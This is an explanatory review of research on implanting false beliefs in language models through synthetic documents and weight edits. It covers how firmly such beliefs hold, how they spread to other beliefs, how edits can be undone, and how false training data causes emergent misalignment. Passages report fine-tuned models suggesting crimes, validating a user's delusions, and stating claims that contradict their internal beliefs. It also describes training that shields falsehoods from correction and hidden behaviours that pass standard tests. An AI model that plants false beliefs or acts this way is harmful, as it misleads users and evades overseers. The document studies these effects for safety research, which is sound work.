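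This may be why consistency matters so much. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted the universe context in places, described it vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents to improve one quality at a time. Making them more consistent with the universe context, or more direct in stating it, increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

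The models believed the claims about as much whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The Bayesian believer in the astronaut example, by contrast, weighs a report by the reliability of the witness. Replacing the documents' technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly changed belief in the others, much as in *Negation Neglect*. The original Llama model could recognise most of the documents as machine-written when asked, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

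### Arguing with the model

Prompted models did well on the indirect tests, so those tests can't show that a model holds a claim firmly. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried to talk the models out of the claims.

In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. SDF models changed their answers only slightly, while prompted models often went back to the true answer. Another test asked the model to find the errors in a passage that supported the false claim. SDF models usually missed the false claim itself, unless it was one of the least plausible claims. The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when criticising a text.

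In a third test, Claude spent four turns arguing against the claim. SDF models mostly stuck to it and often tried to persuade Claude. But Claude's arguments weren't always very strong. One model believed that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when 59% had rejected it. In the published transcript, Claude argues mainly that a 52–48 result was too close to have such immediate legal effects, and doesn't mention the real result.

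The researchers also confronted models with outside facts that contradicted the claims. SDF models generally kept asserting the claims, often replying that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding". A model that replies this way keeps both the claim and the contradicting fact and asserts that they are compatible, so it isn't revising its beliefs in the AGM sense.

Belief fell much further when a simulated web search returned a full description of the true world. But for most types of claim, a search result describing the false world made the original Llama model switch from the true belief to the false one about as often as the SDF models switched back to the truth. The models seem to defer to search results in general, so this test doesn't show that implanted beliefs are especially weak.

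Longer reasoning had little effect on belief in the false claims. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B and tried four methods of making it reason for longer, but none consistently reduced belief. The reasoning reached up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. Once, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Gao and colleagues found that the same model usually abandoned AlphaEdit's changes when it reasoned before answering. The claims and tests differed, but the contrast suggests that a falsehood is harder to dislodge if the model has also learned the beliefs that support it.

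Claims that contradict basic science were still fragile. When shown full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real, SDF models often rejected these claims. This is roughly what the entrenchment account predicts. Every calculation of an orbit or a tide uses an inverse-square law, so there are many proofs that the inverse-cube law is false, and 40,000 documents probably can't replace a premise in all of them. By contrast, very little else depends on whether Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf.

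### Can firmness be measured in advance?

The entrenchment account needs a measure of how firmly the model holds a belief before training, and Slocum and colleagues tried two. They asked the original model to rate each false claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings only weakly predicted the results of training. They also gave it questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests.

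That is good evidence that prior beliefs affect whether a falsehood takes hold, but it doesn't show which other beliefs the model will give up when one does. Finding out would require measuring each related belief separately, and measuring only its probability may not be enough.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. (A diagram in the paper gives 955.) By the usual measure, self-consistency, the model was completely certain of these answers. After the researchers added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when told that six other AI agents had given that answer.

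Xu and colleagues suggest that a belief is firmer if the model also knows the facts around it. For each of 2,000 questions, they collected about eight related facts and calculated

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same for the m related ones. Suppose a model always gets the main question right, gets three related questions right 90% of the time, and gets a fourth right 10% of the time. Its score is 0.52, although the average for the related questions is 0.70. A single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

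They then took the questions that each model had answered with perfect self-consistency and compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy when other agents in the conversation promoted a wrong answer.

| Model | Lowest-scoring 35% | Highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
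| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Beliefs with better-known neighbours were more stable in all four models. Accuracy also fell far less than in the pilot study. Even when every other agent gave the same wrong answer, Qwen3-30B was right 62% of the time on the low-scoring questions and 81% on the high-scoring ones. The pilot's fall to 33.8% therefore isn't typical, and the result depends heavily on the kind of pressure.

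If the score measures firmness, SDF should produce firmer beliefs than direct editing, because its documents also teach the related claims. Nobody seems to have calculated the score for an implanted falsehood.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B to hold new facts more firmly. They taught it 100 facts it didn't know, then trained it to give the same answers when various texts appeared before the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. This training is a form of consistency pressure, and it doesn't depend on the facts being true. The researchers warn that someone could use it to protect false information from correction.

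Drawing on AGM, an experimenter could measure entrenchment more directly by making the model choose between beliefs. Before any training, the experimenter could give the model two statements, such as "gravity follows an inverse-square law" and "a year lasts 365 days", say that one is false, and ask which it would reject. Repeating this for many pairs would produce a ranking, or show that the model's choices are too inconsistent to give one. The experimenter could then implant the false claim without specifying its consequences and see whether the lower-ranked beliefs are the ones that change.

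### Belief or role-play?

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it consistently acts as if the claim were true. Critics object that a model playing a role can do that too. Slocum and colleagues confirmed that this is a problem for the simpler tests. When they told an ordinary Llama model to pretend a false world was real, it scored well on both open-ended and two-choice questions.

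They have several reasons to think that SDF does more than this. The pretending model did much worse when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its beliefs, while SDF models mostly didn't. The pretending model was also less likely than SDF models to repeat the falsehood when doing so would cause real harm, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff.

The researchers also trained a model to pretend, using conversations in which the system prompt described the false world, stated that it was false, and instructed the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer affirmed the claims. Training a model to play a role therefore seems to have a different effect from training it on the documents.

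This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model told to pretend can stop when it is given another instruction, while an SDF model has no such instruction to set aside. The scrutiny test may therefore be better at distinguishing prompting from training than pretence from belief. The comparison with the model trained to pretend has a similar limitation. A prompt always accompanied that model's role, so its behaviour doesn't show what would happen if a model learned a role with no cue attached.

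Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as much as smaller ones did, which is evidence against the objection that more capable models will recognize that the documents are false. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, using 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post, didn't reduce its belief in the claims it learned afterwards. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues accept that developers may later train models to question their own beliefs more effectively.

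The researchers also tested the models with truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. They trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims other than the egregious ones, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But the same thing happened with prompted models, which gave up the claims easily when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of lasting belief.

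A stricter test used probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested whether it could classify the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

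The two sides can still disagree about the claims that the probes caught. The probes relied partly on internal features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which fits the idea that the model treats the claims as a kind of fiction. But they also relied on features associated with things being normal or expected, and the synthetic documents used words like "surprising" unusually often, so a probe might be detecting the documents' style rather than the model's disbelief.

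For the more plausible claims, the model's answers, reasoning and internal representations mostly agree, and it is reasonable to say the model believes them. For inverse-cube gravity, the evidence conflicts. An experimenter who gave the model physics problems would conclude that it believed the law, but one who asked it to correct a physics text could conclude that it didn't.

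## What false training does to neighbouring and unrelated beliefs

Documents that teach a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F could also change its beliefs about subjects unrelated to baking. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests for such changes in two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, after SDF on three egregious claims. One was the cake claim, with 40,000 documents. The others were that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, with 60,000 documents, and that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are, with 80,000.

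The study measured belief with a truth probe instead of asking the models questions. To build the probe, take the average of the model's activations over a set of true statements, μ_T, and over a set of false ones, μ_F. The difference, w = μ_T − μ_F, gives a direction from falsehood to truth. For a new statement with activations a, the probe's estimate that the model represents it as true is

p = σ(w · a)

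where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The statements used to build w were about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The word 'y' means 'and'". On the 8B model, the probe was right 93.5% of the time on average about two other subjects, the locations of cities and which of two numbers is smaller.

For each false claim, a language model wrote 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements, and 20 unrelated statements. The first group, called "implied" statements, don't strictly follow from the claim. For example, one implied statement for the dwarf planet MakeMake II is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, but someone could believe in MakeMake II and consistently deny this.

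### How far the claims spread

| Claim | Model | Claim itself, before and after | Change in implied statements | Change in negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

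In the 8B model, the probe's score for the cake claim rose by 0.38, while its scores for the implied statements hardly moved. The implied statements and their negations both fell slightly, although a statement and its negation can't both become less likely. A general drift in the probe's scores would explain this. Subtracting the change in the negations from the change in the implied statements removes such a drift and leaves a clear effect in three of the six cases (0.33 for cakes in the 3B model, and 0.32 and 0.42 for arithmetic) and almost none in the other three.

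The scores before training are a reason for caution. The probe gave the claim that arithmetic depends on location a 0.68 probability of being true in the 3B model before the model was trained on any documents about it. A probe built from Spanish vocabulary probably doesn't work well on sentences like this, although the model may have already believed the claim. The cake claim also ended at only 0.47 in the 8B model, so that model may have had too little belief in it to affect other beliefs much.

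*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also reports limited spread. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not on tangential ones or in downstream tasks. Slocum and colleagues found that models used implanted claims in practical tasks far more than this, but those tasks, such as programming an oven, depended directly on the claims.

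The false training should not have changed the models' beliefs about unrelated statements. Those beliefs mostly stayed the same in the 8B model, but some shifted in the 3B model.

### A smaller gap between truth and falsehood

The study also scored 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. After training on any of the false claims, the average scores for the true and the false ones were closer together. These are the results for the 8B model:

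| Training data | Examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cake claim | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet claim | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic claim | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Flight bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

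The study concludes that false facts specifically damage a model's ability to track the truth. The last row counts against this, because ordinary mathematics problems reduced the gap by 0.13, more than the cake claim did. The study attributes that reduction to the change of subject matter, but that could also explain the effect of the synthetic documents, which look nothing like conversations about flights.

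The amount of training may also matter. In the 8B model, the gap fell by about 0.025 for every 10,000 false documents, whichever claim they contained. Three data points are too few to establish a rule, and the 3B model doesn't show this pattern. A better control would be synthetic documents written in the same way about something true.

The scores also moved in opposite directions in the two models. In the 8B model, scores for true statements fell while those for false ones stayed near zero. In the 3B model, true statements kept their scores, but the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. The gap between true and false statements was still smaller with a new probe fitted after training, so the old probe pointing in the wrong direction doesn't fully explain the change.

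### Did the most confident beliefs move most?

In the study, implied statements rose more the lower they started (a rank correlation of −0.67), and negations fell more the higher they started (−0.39). Beliefs with more extreme scores therefore tended to change more, but they should have been the hardest to change if confidence measured entrenchment.

Some of this pattern may be arithmetic, since a score of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, although the study also shows it on a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling. Noise in the scores would also pull extreme values towards the middle, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the unrelated statements showed no such trend. The samples are small, though, with 20 statements of each type per claim, and both models were tested on the same statements.

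A larger problem is that the study only measured how far each statement's score moved on its own, whereas a test of entrenchment would have to set one belief against another. The result is therefore only weak evidence against using a probe's score as a proxy for entrenchment, and it doesn't show that firmly held beliefs are easy to overturn.

### Believing in things that don't exist

Another test measures whether a model can still tell real things from invented ones. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether each item on a list is "real or fictional", and recorded the probability of "real" as a share of the combined probability of the two answers. The list included 24 made-up names, each paired with a real one of the same type. For example, they paired the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, and the invented Ondari River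 with the Irrawaddy.

The researchers compared the original Qwen3-8B with 25 versions of it, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The names were unrelated to those facts. They also tested a single model trained by their own method, which puts the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. This method is meant to produce a model that will believe any fact a researcher puts there.

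| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-based method | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All of the loss comes from the models accepting invented things as real. Their confidence in real things rose slightly, and they mostly still recognised famous fiction. For example, the models trained on one fact gave Hogwarts an average confidence of 0.063. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics matched the original model's to within noise, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the damage.

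The prompt-based model scored better even though it had trained on documents about 1,025 facts, most of them presumably false, so the number of falsehoods can't be what matters most. However, its training also included ordinary conversations answered by the original model, and the prompt in this test contained no fact for it to believe. Its score therefore shows how little damage remains when the prompt supplies no false belief, but not how well the model separates real from invented while it holds one.

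### The same documents do less damage earlier in training

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) ran the test in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, where they call the problem reality drift. They suspected that it arises because researchers usually apply SDF to a finished chat model and so disturb what post-training taught it. To avoid this, they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights, Δ, to the weights of the finished model, a method they call grafting.

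They tried it with five of the invented claims from *Negation Neglect*, the study of Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory. Besides belief and separation, they measured how definite the model's preferences were across 500 unrelated items. If P is the probability that the model prefers one item to another, the measure is the average of |2P − 1|, which is 1 for a model that always chooses the same way and 0 for one that chooses at random. All figures here are out of 100:

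| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the claims | Separation of real and made-up | Definiteness of preferences | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 | 66.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 78.1 |

The models in the last two rows believe the false claims about equally, but one has lost 27 points of separation and half the definiteness of its preferences, while the other has lost 7 points of separation and very little else. Continuing ordinary SDF increased belief and slightly improved separation, so drift doesn't simply grow with belief.

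In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents mixed with ordinary web text, then post-trained it themselves. The documents described a model with a hidden commitment to animal welfare and mentioned invented organisations. The finished model believed those organisations existed, but its average belief in other made-up names rose by only 5 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 when the documents came after post-training. The model also showed the trained behaviour less strongly, and its post-training used just 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial model gets.

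Logic can't explain this difference, because whether orrenite exists doesn't depend on who won a race or on when the model read about orrenite. The losses do resemble the drowning effect, in which a revision also removes unrelated beliefs that are too weakly entrenched, since models kept their beliefs about famous things and lost the weaker ones about names they had never seen. But a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment doesn't obviously explain why the order of training matters.

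Putting a fixed tag at the start of every document in ordinary SDF also reduces the damage. Averaged over four hidden behaviours, belief in made-up names fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, but the trained behaviours also became weaker.

The damage appears in different places depending on how it is measured. When asked directly, the models with hidden behaviours accepted more invented things as real. In probes of their activations, the main change in Qwen3-14B was that real things looked less real. They fell from 76% to 60% after ordinary SDF, while made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. This resembles the Llama-3 8B result, where belief in true statements fell and belief in false ones didn't rise.

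### True answers that make a model more credulous

Training can change unrelated beliefs even if it contains no false claims. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. One was accurate and plainly written, one had the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of food being "pure" or "compromised", and one was pseudoscience. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, and another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

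| Subject | Score before training | Accurate, plain | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.41 | +0.86 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

True statements can't imply a false one, so accurate advice about food can't imply a pseudoscientific claim about the weather. The model must have picked up something other than the content. Graham and colleagues suggest that it infers what kind of person would write such answers and then responds as that person would on other subjects. People make similar guesses, since someone who calls food "compromised" is probably more likely than average to believe in crystal healing, even if all their statements about refrigeration are correct. Graham and colleagues' suggestion fits the view, mentioned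 by Hase and colleagues, that a language model simulates many speakers.

The scores probably exaggerate the change in belief. Scores on the control questions should have stayed the same but moved in both directions, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring tone. A more direct test used messages from users with dangerous delusions. The average score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after training on accurate answers in a wellness tone, and to 0.10 after training on pseudoscience. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected them, while the wellness model sympathised and called their wish to take decisive action understandable.

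Fine-tuning on economics produced the clearest example of training that changed answers to logically unrelated questions. The researchers trained models on 200 economics answers with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant, then asked them which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The right-wing model chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-wing one. The words "left" and "right" may be the only connection between the topics, since the preference for east over west didn't change.

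Parikh's relevance condition, which protects beliefs that share no vocabulary with a new claim, would forbid most of these changes. But AGM describes a believer who receives only a claim, whereas a model in training also learns from how the text expresses it. Graham and colleagues leave open what causes the effect. Putting five training examples in the original model's prompt moved it in the same direction, usually by less, so at least some of the associations existed before fine-tuning.

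### Retraining and undoing an edit

If a developer discovers the falsehood and trains the model on the truth, the neighbouring beliefs may not recover. There is little direct evidence on this, but one of Niwa and colleagues' models got slightly worse at new questions after training on corrected answers, which is discouraging.

Some of the unrelated damage may be easier to repair than the falsehood itself. Nutter and colleagues installed a hidden behaviour in models by training them on documents, then trained the same models on conversations in which the models mostly behaved normally. For Qwen3-14B, a probe's score for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 84 to 65 after the documents, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It recovered to 75 after the conversations, although they weren't designed to teach the model what exists.

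For a direct edit to the weights, it may be possible to reverse the change itself. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, split an edited weight matrix into components and look for the edit in the largest ones. Their method works in three steps:

1. Remove all the largest components to get a rough idea of how the model answered before anyone edited it.
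2. Give each entry in those components an adjustable gate between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the gates until the model answers the chosen questions like the rough version, while disturbing as little else as possible.

Selectively reversing edits doesn't require the original model or the correct answers. In one test on GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, removing the largest components altogether meant the model kept its previous answers on only 21% of the edits that were supposed to stay. The selective method raised this to 74%. Editing the chosen facts a second time preserved 85%, but a developer must know the right answers to do that. These figures concern other edited facts, so they don't show whether beliefs near a reversed edit recover.

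### Correcting a model in conversation

A user can also try to correct a model without changing its weights. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of their specially trained Qwen3-8B, asked about them, and then objected twice that reliable sources contradict them. The model still asserted the falsehood in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The objections didn't include any evidence, so a stronger argument might have worked better.

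In one transcript, the prompt given to a version of OLMo-2-7B stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user asked how this fits with Apple's own account of its founding in Cupertino, California, in 1976. The model replied that people were confused by a 2006 rebranding, which it had made up. It kept the claim by inventing an auxiliary belief, as someone who believes the Great Wall is visible from space might invent clouds over China to explain why an astronaut couldn't see it. The model also mentioned that a designer had drawn the logo for the original Apple Computer in 1977, but did not address the fact that this was 18 years before the founding date it was defending.

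Training on a claim may also weaken a model's ability to judge documents that support it. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models rated synthetic documents about the claim they were trained on as more realistic than the original Llama model did. A warning that the documents are fake might therefore be less convincing after training.

Even a model with no implanted beliefs often handles withdrawn evidence badly. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. All ten correctly chose the candidate with priority. The researchers then withdrew that priority and asked again.

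The models correctly switched 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but kept their answer only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate had the highest score and so was still the right choice. They often rejected a conclusion because they had lost one reason for it. A model that ruled out the original candidate and chose the better of the others would get every case of the first kind right, so the 93.1% is not strong evidence that the models reasoned about the remaining information.

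Short written reasoning raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of task. Fine-tuning on examples of retraction worked much better, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of task.

In belief revision, withdrawing a premise is called a contraction, and a conclusion should survive it if another proof still supports that conclusion. Suppose a user tells a model to disregard everything the Apollo astronauts said about the Great Wall. The facts about eyesight and distance still show that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon. But a model that responds as Park and colleagues' models often did could drop that true belief along with the testimony, even though nobody has told it anything false.

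## When a model states the falsehood but still represents the truth

Training a model on a false claim doesn't always remove the true belief. A model may answer that Britain voted to stay in the European Union while a truth probe on its internal representations still rates the real result as truer. Its beliefs are then inconsistent. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that models with this inconsistency were more likely to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects.

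### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts against what its developers and users want. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) limits the term "emergent misalignment" to bad behaviour that appears outside the subject of the training and that a loss of ability doesn't fully explain.

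Data that is merely wrong can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects. When a user asked the copy trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity they labelled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They argue that bad advice activates a kind of character the model learned about in pretraining.

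Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Training on the same content as code instead of advice caused about half as much misalignment.

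### Five grades of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether misalignment depends on how strongly a model disbelieves its training data. They had Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, write wrong answers to questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five grades.

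In an example from a smaller Qwen model, the question is where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The grade 1 answer is Madrid, the grade 3 answer is London, and the grade 5 answer is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. It isn't obvious why London is more wrong than Madrid, so the middle grades are probably rough.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each grade and asked it unrelated questions from two tests of misalignment, one from Betley's study and one from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, misaligned answers to Betley's questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after the worst. In each of the four subjects, misalignment correlated with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, at above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. Scores on a test of general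 knowledge fell only slightly, so the misalignment wasn't just a general loss of ability.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect advice, so their results don't show the same gradient. Their scoring may partly explain this, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those answers.

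After training, different ways of measuring belief gave different results. Qwen3.6-27B's answers in its own words were about as wrong as its training data, but it still preferred the true answer when choosing from a list. The worse the errors in training were, the less the truth probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

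### One false fact at a time

The second experiment is closer to knowledge editing, because each model learned only one false fact. The researchers started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that the original model represented as true. They rejected the other eight because the model had no true belief about them for the training to overturn.

For each fact, the model wrote answers to 120 questions under two different system prompts. For Brexit, the two versions were:

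- Instructed-false: the prompt told the model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won the 2016 referendum, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
- Immersive-false: the prompt described a world where Remain had won, including what happened afterwards, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only questions and answers. One question was whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

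To measure how much of the true belief survived, they calculated

B = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false ones) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive B means that the probe still rates the truth as truer than the falsehood.

All the fine-tuned models stated the false fact in their answers, but among the instructed-false models, those with a higher B were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's. The 0.96 apparently leaves out a fact about Pluto, for which the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. The paper doesn't explain the exception, and removing one fact from about a dozen can change a correlation considerably.

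In most immersive-false models, B was below zero, so the probe rated the falsehood as truer. These models were also less misaligned for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on AISI's, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. The difference varied a lot between facts and was close to zero for three.

Screening the training data for harmful content would probably have missed the problem. On the seven facts checked, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in two datasets of harmful medical and financial advice. Neither could distinguish the instructed-false data from the immersive-false data. A simple classifier based on word counts did so with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact absent from its training data, where guessing would give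 50%.

The researchers also tried persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The vectors detected that both datasets were false but mostly didn't distinguish between them. The exception was sycophancy, which was higher in the instructed-false data for all seven facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this reflects the prompt, which required compliance, more than the resulting misalignment.

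### Does the inconsistency cause the misalignment?

The researchers chose the training data and compared it with matched true answers, so the false data fairly clearly caused misalignment. The evidence that it did so by creating an inconsistency is only correlational.

The two prompts suggest another explanation. The model that wrote the instructed-false answers was told to mislead people, while the one that wrote the immersive-false answers was told that it was right. Some of that difference could have passed into the answers and, through them, into the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call this possibility "distilling misalignment".

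Models can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used LoRA throughout, training the model on answers it had written itself.

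Distillation can't explain every case of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced it by reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and no examples written by a misled or misleading model. But distillation could explain the difference between the two Brexit datasets.

A gap between what a model states and what it represents might also be a symptom of misalignment rather than a cause of it. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on misaligned examples became more dishonest in general, making statements that contradicted their measured beliefs.

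The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the most misaligned models were those whose activations distinguished least between the truth and the trained kind of error, while in the second they were those whose activations still distinguished the two most clearly. Measures of belief disagree somewhat in both experiments, but "the model still represents the truth" describes only the second. Even there, surviving belief in the truth can't fully explain the misalignment, because misalignment rose with it more slowly in the immersive-false models.

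A better test would keep the training answers the same and vary the belief. An experimenter could first use synthetic documents to convince one copy of a model that Remain won, then train both that copy and the original on the instructed-false answers. If disbelief causes the misalignment, the convinced copy should end up less misaligned than the original.

It is also unclear whether these models represent their answers as false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice. The model might be misleading Alice, but more likely it has learned to give her wrong answers by reflex. It might even have learned that a different answer is correct when Alice asks. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers about Brexit could have learned a response to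 the topic without trying to deceive anyone.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list several kinds of training that they didn't test:

- synthetic document fine-tuning
- direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers
- mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training
- full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights

They also tested only Qwen and Gemma models, and didn't test facts from after the models' training data ended. Leaving out synthetic documents matters most here, because several of the earlier experiments used them. There is some reason to expect such documents to have a weaker effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while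 fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same documents did.

If misalignment appears, further training may not fully remove it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suppressed it with a few hundred harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after this kind of repair, a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

### A coherent falsehood may spread further

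Suppose a developer wants a model to say that Remain won. These results suggest that describing a whole world where Remain won would cause less misalignment than telling the model to assert it. But the coherent version also gives the falsehood more room to spread. Someone who fully accepts that Remain won should conclude that:

- the EU has 28 members, not 27
- Britain never triggered Article 50, the procedure for leaving
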